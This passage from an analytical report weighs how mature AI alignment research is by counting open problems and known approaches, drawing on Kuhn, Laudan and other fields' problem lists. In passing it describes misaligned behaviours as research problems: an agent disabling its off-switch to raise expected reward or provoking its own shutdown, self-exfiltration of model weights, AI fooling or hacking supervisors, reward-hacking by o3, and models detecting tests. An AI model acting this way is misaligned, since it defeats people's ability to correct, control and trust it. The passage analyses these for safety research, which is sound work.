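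A status describes the best available method, and it can stay the same while the harm gets worse. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of attempts to make abusive images, and companies responsible for 80% of image generation install it. If abusers' attempts are spread across companies in the same proportions as all image generation, the filter blocks about 79% of them. If abusers all move to generators without the filter, it blocks none, and improving it would not help much.

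Even child safety has a scientific gap. The contributors want methods that remove an open-weight model's ability to make such images so thoroughly that later fine-tuning can't restore it. This is the unsolved problem of tamper resistance that Casper and colleagues describe, so "adoption" alone isn't enough for models that anyone can download.

Knowledge gaps are larger in other areas. The contributors call the auditing of AI systems an immature field and want ways to verify AI systems that supervise others. The companion report sets out ten principles for agents, including traceable identity and the ability to interrupt an agent. Developers already have shared tools for some of these principles, but stability among many agents remains a research problem. This fits the statuses in the 2024 list, which are "partial" for models acting as agents and "proposed" for many agents together.

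The contributors also think that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. They negotiated the text of their document and published no votes, so readers cannot tell how many of them would have put a given problem in a different group.

### What a count of research agendas measures

Arb Research, a research consultancy, publishes a yearly review of technical AI safety. The third edition covers the year to the end of November 2025 and organises about 800 links into roughly 70 research agendas. An agenda can span several organisations and may be based on a shared method, a shared aim or a group of people who work together.

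The reviewers also matched the agendas to 13 older alignment problems from *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*, which the researcher known as davidad published in 2023. Several of the problems concern superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) gives the counts.

| Older problem | Agendas | Closest problem on the three lists |
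|---|---|---|
| Human values are fragile and hard to specify | 24 | Value learning (2021); choice of values (2024) |
| An AI with a goal has reasons to resist correction | 6 | None |
| Preventing an AI catastrophe may itself take dangerous AI | 1 | None |
| Goals learned in training may go wrong in new situations | 29 | Fine-tuning (2024) |
| Agents with different aims all tend to seek survival and resources | 8 | Models acting as agents (2024), in part |
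| Plans that would prevent a catastrophe may be too complex to check | 0 | Scalable oversight (2024), in part |
| A superintelligence can fool human supervisors | 26 | Evaluations (2024); monitoring (2025) |
| A superintelligence can hack software supervisors | 13 | Proxy gaming (2021), in part |
| People may be unable to bargain over values with a superintelligence | 3 | None |
| Humanlike minds aren't necessarily safe | 3 | None |
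| Someone else may deploy an unsafe superintelligence first | 3 | Governance (2024) |
| A confined AI may get itself out | 8 | None |
| Drastic action to prevent a catastrophe should be fair | 4 | Governance (2024), in part |

The counts add up to 128, far more than the number of agendas, because one agenda can count towards several problems. Three problems account for 79 of the 128 (62%): specifying values, goals that go wrong in new situations, and fooling human supervisors.

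As *Methodology* explains, each match is the reviewers' best guess about which problems an agenda would affect if it succeeded, not an estimate of whether it will succeed. The 24 matches for the problem of specifying values therefore don't show that it has 24 solutions, or even 24 partial ones. Arb Research calls the review "shallow" because the reviewers aren't specialists in most of the work and spent only about two hours on each entry.

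Sparse dictionaries show how large the gap can be. The reviewers matched this agenda to all three of the most popular problems because readable dictionaries might help researchers spot deception and other misbehaviour. The agenda therefore adds one to each problem's count, even though disappointing results led DeepMind's team to put less effort into it.

Agendas also differ greatly in size. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people, "in some sense", work on improving models by repeatedly adjusting their output, mostly at AI companies. Other agendas have only a handful of people. The argument for this approach relies on a long series of assumptions, including that deception is hard for a model to get right on its first attempt. If an important one is false, having many people work on the agenda won't make up for it.

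A low count can mislead too. No agenda is matched to the problem of plans that are too complex to check, but one aim of debate is to let people judge arguments they couldn't follow unaided. A rater who went by the count would give this problem the status "none", although the methods could justify "proposed". The reviewers also admit that they mostly captured work that people can already write papers about.

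The review's counts, 24 for specifying values and 6 for correction, are therefore evidence that researchers pay much more attention to which values an AI should have than to whether it will let people change them.

### Older problems that the lists leave out

Five of the 13 older problems have no close counterpart among the 45 listed problems, although the lists may touch on them in passing. This is partly because the 2021 and 2024 lists favour problems that people could soon start work on.

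The most important omission is probably corrigibility, an AI's acceptance of correction. Suppose an agent scores 1 for finishing its task and 0 otherwise. There is a 30% chance that people will switch it off before it finishes, and disabling the switch would lower its score by 0.05. Its expected score is 0.70 if it leaves the switch alone and 0.95 if it disables the switch. An agent that maximizes its expected score would therefore disable the switch, even if it had no desire to survive.

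One fix is to give the agent a score of 1 for being switched off as well. It then expects 1 if it leaves the switch alone, so it has no reason to disable it, but it also has no reason to repair a broken switch. If the task might fail, the agent does better by provoking people into switching it off. Getting the incentives right is already awkward for one switch, and corrigibility also covers changes to an agent's goals and to any successors it builds.

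The escape of a confined AI is also missing from the three lists, but it appears in the 2025 survey. Four respondents rated preventing "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights to outside computers, at a mean of 4 for importance and only 2.75 for tractability. The Shallow Review matches eight agendas to the problem. One is monitoring models' written reasoning, a method that is becoming less reliable.

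Some other omissions are easier to defend. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety calls the 13 problems "noncanonical" and describes each as a core challenge or assumption in one particular view of the field. Three of them assume that someone will have to take drastic action to prevent an AI catastrophe. A researcher who expects safety to come from many gradual improvements would not consider the fairness or complexity of such an action an open problem in alignment.

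Even people who accept the older problems may respond by changing them. In his 2023 list, davidad hoped to avoid the difficulty of specifying human values. He proposed to specify only the absence of a catastrophe, and perhaps a few limited tasks such as supplying clean water, to give humanity more time. The plan may be sensible, but a rater would have to mark the original problem as "recast".

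## What the share of problems with known approaches says about maturity

We need an account of how a field matures to judge its maturity from the percentage of its problems with known approaches. Philosophers of science have two that deal with problems directly. Thomas Kuhn thought that researchers in mature fields work on problems they expect to be able to solve, while Larry Laudan measured progress by the problems a theory has already solved.

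### Puzzles and solved problems

Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) uses the word "paradigm" for an achievement, such as Newton's mechanics, that a scientific community takes as its model. At first a paradigm is mostly a promise, based on success with a few selected examples. Scientists then spend most of their careers fulfilling that promise, and Kuhn compares the problems of this "normal science" to puzzles. A puzzle in this sense is sure to have a solution, so a jigsaw made of random pieces from two boxes doesn't qualify. There are also rules about what counts as a solution. The pieces of a jigsaw have to interlock without gaps, so a child who scatters them into a pretty pattern hasn't solved it.

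Kuhn would judge a listed problem by whether people in the field are confident that a solution exists and would recognise it. The problem's status may not show this. Running a leading AI model in encrypted form is only "proposed", but it is a good puzzle because success would be obvious. Reward hacking is "partial", yet researchers have no agreed way to tell when they have solved it. None of the 45 problems on the three lists has an agreed test for everything it describes, so Kuhn would probably accept few of them as puzzles.

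Kuhn doesn't think puzzles are the most important problems. He says pressing problems, such as curing cancer or designing a lasting peace, often aren't puzzles. He also thinks a paradigm can insulate scientists from socially important problems they can't state in its terms. Normal science seems to advance quickly partly because scientists concentrate on problems they should be able to solve if they are ingenious enough. For Kuhn, choosing such problems is normal in a mature science. That choice is less reassuring in alignment, because AI companies keep releasing models whether or not the hardest questions are convenient to study.

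Kuhn also describes measurement without a shared theory. In the eighteenth century, people who measured electrical attraction with pan balances got inconsistent, complicated results that were of little use. Coulomb succeeded because he already thought of electricity as particles acting on one another at a distance, and he designed his apparatus to measure the force between them. Some measurements in alignment resemble those made with pan balances. METR found that o3 cheated far more often on one set of tasks than on another, but nobody has a theory that would predict the rate on a third set.

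Kuhn's example of the moon's motion also bears on recast problems. For much of the eighteenth century, scientists failed to derive the observed motion from Newton's laws, and some suggested changing the law of gravitation at short distances. According to Kuhn, that would have defined a new puzzle instead of solving the old one. In 1750, someone worked out how to apply the original law successfully. Similarly, a long run of failures doesn't prove that laboratories were right to give up on complete reverse engineering, though they may have been.

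Laudan's account, in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), is closer to a formula. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* (2002) explains, he defines a theory's problem-solving effectiveness as

effectiveness = solved empirical problems − anomalies − conceptual problems

with each problem weighted by its importance. Empirical problems are about the world, and conceptual problems are faults in the theory, such as vagueness or inconsistency. An anomaly is a problem that the theory fails to solve but a rival has solved. Moser (1991), in *Scientific Rationality and Progress*, explains that Laudan has a separate class for problems that no theory has solved, and these don't appear in the subtraction.

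Suppose a field has 100 equally important problems and two theories without conceptual faults. Theory A solves 30 of the problems, and theory B solves 20, ten of which A also solves. A therefore has ten anomalies (the problems only B solves) and an effectiveness of 30 − 10 = 20, while B has 20 anomalies and an effectiveness of 20 − 20 = 0. The 60 problems that neither theory solves don't affect these scores, and adding another thousand unsolved problems wouldn't either.

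Laudan therefore wouldn't count a "none" against alignment, but he would judge a method more harshly if it failed where a rival succeeded. For example, sparse dictionaries did poorly at several practical tasks, and this became a much stronger argument against them once researchers showed that simpler tools could do some of those tasks.

The weak point of this account is its use of "solved", because Laudan holds that a theory can solve a problem whether or not it is true or well confirmed. Koertge (1981), in *In Praise of Truth and Substantive Rationality*, asks whether "All snow is pink" would then solve the problem of what colour snow is. Koertge also imagines two inmates of a madhouse, one of whom wants to know why he is Napoleon. They explain this to their own satisfaction, then explain why he has no white horse, and so make steady progress by their own standards. Alignment has had milder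 cases of people judging success by their own standards. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 defences, and most of the inventors had reported near-perfect results on their own tests.

Moser objects that Laudan's measure also rewards makeshift repairs. A developer who blocked 500 known jailbreak prompts one at a time could claim 500 solved problems and still have no defence against a new prompt. Both objections are good reasons to require a test that outsiders accept before a problem counts as solved. It is also unclear what counts as one problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the orbit of Mars could be one problem for Newton's theory, or infinitely many, one for the planet's position at each moment.

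### The pre-paradigmatic label

People who work on alignment often call it "pre-paradigmatic", meaning it hasn't reached the stage of normal science. Dovetail, a group that works on agent foundations, applies the label both to its own specialty and to alignment in general. Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic* says the label fits because researchers have no generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods for making progress. They do agree on a cluster of phenomena and problems that they want a paradigm for. Many of Dovetail's research problems are therefore about finding definitions or clearing up confusions.

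The three lists support the first half of this better than the second. They overlap on hidden behaviour, attacks and the choice of values, so there is some agreement about the problems. But none has a close counterpart to corrigibility, which some researchers consider central. Researchers also tend to agree less as the problems become more specific. For example, two researchers may both want to prevent deception but disagree about whether a model has beliefs it could misrepresent.

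Some alignment researchers dislike the label "pre-paradigmatic". They see it mostly on a few websites where alignment researchers talk to one another, and much less in the wider field of machine learning, where people already share benchmarks, conferences and standard experimental methods. They also worry that the label gives researchers who think every existing approach is fundamentally confused an excuse not to read about any of them, and that if funders prefer pre-paradigmatic work, nobody has much reason to settle on a paradigm. A more basic doubt is whether Kuhn's stages apply at all, since he drew most of his examples from physics, chemistry and astronomy, and much of alignment is closer to engineering.

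The label fits some problems much better than others. Work on small adversarial changes to images looks like normal science because researchers share a definition of an attack and compete on a public leaderboard for gains of a few percentage points. Value clarification has nothing comparable. Kuhn might add that the researchers studying image attacks have made progress partly by choosing a question narrow enough to score. Counting each group of problems separately can show this variation, which a single label for the whole field hides.

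### What the lists leave out

A problem list is not a random sample of a field's problems. Authors leave out solved problems, which lowers the share with known approaches, and they tend to favour problems that somebody can start on, which raises it.

| Problems in the field | Number | Chance of being listed | Number listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 30 | 0% | 0 |
| Partly solved | 40 | 80% | 32 |
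| Untouched | 30 | 30% | 9 |
| Total | 100 | | 41 |

Of the 100 problems in the field, 70 (70%) have a known approach. Leaving out the 30 solved problems lowers the share to 57% (40 of 70). Favouring problems with a known approach then raises it to 78% (32 of the 41 on the list).

There is a simple rule for the second effect. Take the ratio of partly solved to untouched problems in the field, and multiply it by how much likelier a partly solved problem is to get onto the list:

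(40 ÷ 30) × (0.8 ÷ 0.3) = 32 ÷ 9

We can also apply the rule in reverse. Suppose the three lists were equally biased in favour of problems that are now "partial" over those that are only "proposed".

| List | Share at partial or higher | Share after correcting for the invented bias |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9 of 12 (75%) | 53% |
| 2024 | 13 of 18 (72%) | 49% |
| 2025 | 9 of 15 (60%) | 36% |

Nobody knows the real size of the bias, so the last column isn't an estimate. But a preference of this size doesn't seem far-fetched, and it would mean that about half of the problems or fewer, rather than most, have a method that helps.

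The correction doesn't work for the lower cut-off. Every problem on the three lists is at least "proposed", which could mean either that the field has no untouched problems or that authors never list them. The second explanation is plausible, because authors usually add an idea for tackling each problem they list.

Selection bias matters less if we rate the same list twice. The twelve problems that Hendrycks and colleagues chose in 2021 are the same twelve in 2026, so a change in their statuses can't come from a change in selection. Comparing different lists is riskier. The oldest list has the highest share of problems with known approaches and the newest, on interpretability, has the lowest. This could mean that interpretability is less mature than the rest of the field, but it could also be because researchers have had five years to work on the oldest list and less than two on the newest.

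#### Why progress can make a list longer

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people which of two short clips looked better, so nobody had to write a formula for a backflip. It had been hard to get a machine to attempt something that people can recognise but not specify, and this work removed much of that difficulty. The method grew into reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and in 2023 Casper, Davies and colleagues described 23 problems with it, most of which would have been hard to state in 2016.

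Ziosi and colleagues make the same point about their own list in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. They say that many of their problems are visible only because people have already made substantial progress, and that an area with few entries may be one that nobody understands well enough to describe its problems. They place only four of their 39 labels under evaluating risks, compared with 11 under analysing them. If they are right, the low count shouldn't reassure us, because deciding how much risk is acceptable may just have been explored less.

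Some philosophers would count the longer list as progress in itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Yafeng Shan holds that science progresses when people propose more useful research problems together with their solutions. This seems right about RLHF, but it makes maturity harder to judge by shares. If an area has one problem and researchers find a method that partly solves it, the share at "partial" is 100%. If the method then works well enough for people to notice three new problems, for which they have only ideas, the share falls to 25% even though researchers know more than before.

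Taken too far, this argument would let us read any result as good news. If a long list and a short one can both be signs of maturity, we can learn very little from length and have to look at the entries themselves. An entry is evidence of a well-explored problem if it includes the methods people have tried and the conditions under which they fail, but not if it contains only a remark that something "is poorly understood", however many other entries are on the list.

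#### Listing what one wants funded

People who write problem lists often need money for the research they recommend. Funders have little reason to pay for work on a problem that is nearly solved, and may hesitate over one that nobody knows how to begin. Writers who want grants therefore do best to list problems that are important, unsolved and promising. This incentive has much the same effect as a preference for problems that researchers already know how to start on, and the two are hard to separate.

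Koertge noticed a similar difficulty in Laudan's theory. Laudan holds that a fact about the world becomes a problem only when people feel it is worth solving. He therefore needs to explain why scientists feel this about some facts and not others, and Koertge doubted that he could explain such "fashions in problems". These fashions can change quickly, as when proxy gaming dropped out of the 2022 follow-up and became a main concern again by 2025.

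Authors often seek funding for a problem because they think it matters, and many have spent years on it. They can influence which problems a rater sees, but their optimism doesn't affect a status that rests on later evidence from other people, such as whether a defence survived an outsider's attack.

### Problem lists in other fields

Ziosi and colleagues cite the mathematician David Hilbert as a precedent for their approach. In 1900, Hilbert published 23 problems that he hoped would guide mathematics in the new century. He was convinced that every definite mathematical problem has either an answer or a proof that no answer is possible, which is very close to Kuhn's idea of a puzzle.

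Max Dehn solved Hilbert's third problem, about cutting up solids and reassembling them, within the year. Others took much longer or ended in ways that Hilbert hadn't expected. The tenth problem was to find a procedure for deciding whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, and in 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that there can't be one. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the first problem, about the sizes of infinite sets, can't be settled from the standard axioms of mathematics. Mathematicians accept these as results, but they still disagree about what would count as solving the sixth, which is to find axioms for physics.

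In 1901, many of Hilbert's problems had no known approach, although mathematics was one of the most mature subjects. A low share of problems with known approaches is therefore weak evidence of immaturity in a field where everyone can recognise a solution. Alignment, by contrast, has partial methods for most of its listed problems but few agreed ways to tell when a problem is solved.

Neuroscience is perhaps a closer comparison, because neuroscientists also study complicated systems that nobody designed line by line. *The Unsolved Problems of Neuroscience* (Adolphs, 2015) also lists 23 problems and sorts most of them by when people might solve them.

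| Group | Problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Solved, or soon will be | 4 | How single neurons compute |
| Solvable within 50 years | 8 | How learning and memory work |
| Solvable, but nobody knows when | 5 | How to cure psychiatric and neurological diseases |
| Perhaps never solvable | 3 | How and why conscious experience arises |
| Questions about the field itself | 3 | What counts as an explanation of how the brain works |

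Adolphs expected answers to 12 of the 23 (52%) within 50 years. Like a tractability score, this is a forecast, so we shouldn't compare it with the share of alignment problems that have a method. His way of handling scale is more useful. He lists the complete wiring diagram of a nervous system three times, with a worm's (about 300 neurons) in the first group, a mouse's (70 million) in the second and a human's (80 billion) in the third. Interpretability lists could likewise have separate entries for networks of different sizes, because splitting a network into parts is much easier for a toy network than for a leading model.

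He also keeps solved problems on the list and separates out questions about what would count as an answer. Alignment researchers rarely do either, so their lists omit some of the field's successes and mix problems that need a method with problems that need a definition.

Conservation biologists have gone further and checked an old list. In *One Hundred Questions of Importance to the Conservation of Global Biological Diversity*, Sutherland and colleagues (2009) started with 2,291 questions from 761 people and reduced them to 100 through voting and a two-day workshop. Almost a decade after that work, Jucker and colleagues (2018) revisited the 100 questions in *Ten-Year Assessment of the 100 Priority Questions for Global Biodiversity Conservation*.

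They used a questionnaire to measure each question's relevance, meaning how much an answer would help conservation, and counted the review articles on it to measure research effort. Many of the questions that people considered highly relevant but that had few reviews concerned freshwater ecosystems, the influence of social structures on how people treat the environment, or the effects of conservation projects.

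This is a good way to find neglected questions, but it doesn't show how many of the 100 anyone has answered. A question can attract dozens of reviews because researchers keep disagreeing about it. Arb Research's count of alignment agendas has the same limitation. Still, Jucker and colleagues used a fixed list, so nobody could improve the result by rewriting the questions. Rating the 2021 alignment list every year, with the same rules and different raters, would take little effort, and we would learn more from it than from another new list.

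### Open problems that AI has solved

AI systems have begun to settle questions in mathematics and computer science that had been open for decades. An early example is in multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Volker Strassen's 1969 method multiplies two four-by-four matrices with 49 multiplications of single numbers instead of the usual 64. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that Google DeepMind's system of that name, which uses language models to write and improve programs, found a method for complex numbers that needs only 48.

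Later systems have settled better-known questions, some with computer-checked proofs. The age of a problem is thus a poor guide to how long it will stay open, and the status "none" can apply only as of a particular date. A rater who gives an alignment problem that status should record the date, and a planner shouldn't assume that the status will last.

Alignment problems won't necessarily be solved in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a goal effectively recognisable if a routine or mechanical test can show that somebody has reached it. Mathematical proofs meet this standard unusually well when they are written for a proof checker, a program that verifies every step. Mathematicians then need to check only that the theorem at the end is the one they wanted and that the proof checker is sound. They don't need to read every line or trust the AI that wrote the proof.

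Few alignment problems have a test like this. Suppose an AI system proposes 10,000 methods for making models honest, and ten of them work. A perfect test would pass only those ten. A test that also passes 1% of the failures would let through about 100 bad methods, so only about 9% of the methods that passed would work. Generating 100,000 proposals of the same quality wouldn't raise that percentage, because the good and bad methods would increase at the same rate. If the system learned which features help a method pass, the percentage could fall further.

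Alignment researchers who use AI also have a problem of trust that mathematicians don't. A dishonest AI can't get a false theorem past a sound proof checker. But if the same AI designs a method for making its successors honest, people have to judge the method partly by testing models, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

Some parts of alignment are closer to mathematics. UK AISI wants to know, for instance, whether theory can put a limit on how much of its safety training a model loses in later fine-tuning. An AI system could prove such a limit, perhaps quite soon, and a computer could check the proof. Researchers would still have to test whether real models meet the theorem's assumptions. So a problem marked "none" could move to "proposed" very quickly, but it would need experiments to reach "partial".

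Making safeguards survive tampering, which Casper and colleagues describe as unaddressed for open-weight models, is somewhere in between. Researchers can measure whether a given attack succeeds, so an AI system could try thousands of defences and automatically discard most of the failures. But a defence that survives every known attack may still fail against a new one.

### What a planner can do with the count

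For a government planning to spend a great deal on alignment within two years, the count is useful mainly as a guide to what money can do for each problem. Where a method is "partial" and there is a good test, planners can pay for more computing power, staff and trials and see whether the results improve. Where a method is "partial" but there is no agreed test, as with honesty, they should probably pay for the test first, because otherwise the programme will produce many results and no way to choose between them. A "proposed" method needs a trial on current models before anyone scales it up. Planners can fund work on a problem that has no method, but they can't schedule when it will be solved.

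Work on "partial" problems is easier to organise, but the planners also shouldn't assume that it should therefore come first. Suppose success requires solving all 12 problems on a list, nine of which are "partial" and three "proposed", as on the 2021 list. The probabilities below are invented and independent.

| Programme | Chance for each "partial" problem | Chance for each "proposed" problem | Chance of solving all 12 |
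|---|---|---|---|
| No extra effort | 90% | 30% | 1% |
| Scale up existing methods | 99% | 30% | 2.5% |
| Look for better methods | 90% | 60% | 8% |
| Do both | 99% | 60% | 20% |

Scaling up almost eliminates failure on nine of the 12 problems, but the overall chance of success is still tiny because of the other three. A planner told only that "75% of the problems have a method that helps" would have no reason to expect this. If the remaining quarter includes a problem that must be solved, the case for a crash programme is weaker than the share suggests.

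The Manhattan Project offers some encouragement for funding unproven methods. When it began in 1942, nobody knew which way of separating uranium would work on an industrial scale, so the project built plants for several methods at once, as well as reactors to make plutonium. That strategy made sense because physicists knew what they needed to produce and could measure how much of it they had. Planners could likewise fund several competing approaches to overseeing very capable models, but without an agreed test, they might not be able to tell which one worked best.

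Some evidence also takes time to gather, whatever the budget. Researchers can run a thousand attacks on a defence in parallel, but they can't find out in a month whether it will hold up against a year of new attacks.

Repeating the count after a year or two would help decide which approaches to back. Moser explains that Laudan distinguished how well a research tradition solves problems now from how fast it is improving. In Laudan's view, it is always rational to pursue the tradition that is improving faster than its rivals, even without good enough grounds yet to accept it. An approach that went from two partly solved problems to six in a year might therefore deserve more of the new money than one that stayed at ten. The 2025 expert ratings would be a useful supplement, because they concern what money can buy and didn't closely follow the statuses.

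Even repeated counts show only how far researchers have come since the first one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this limit with a journey. If I want to get as far from Helsinki as possible, I can measure my success by the distance from home, but if I want to reach San Francisco, I need to know how far I still have to go. Planners with a deadline need to know the remaining distance, which depends on which problems they have to solve and which they could avoid.

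Whether all the problems must be solved or only one can matter more than their statuses. In the table, scaling up existing methods had a 2.5% chance of success because all three "proposed" problems had to be solved. If solving any one of the three were enough, the chance of solving at least one would be 66%, and the chance for the whole programme would be 60%. None of the three lists systematically records which of its problems could substitute for one another, so the planners would have to work this out before setting a budget.
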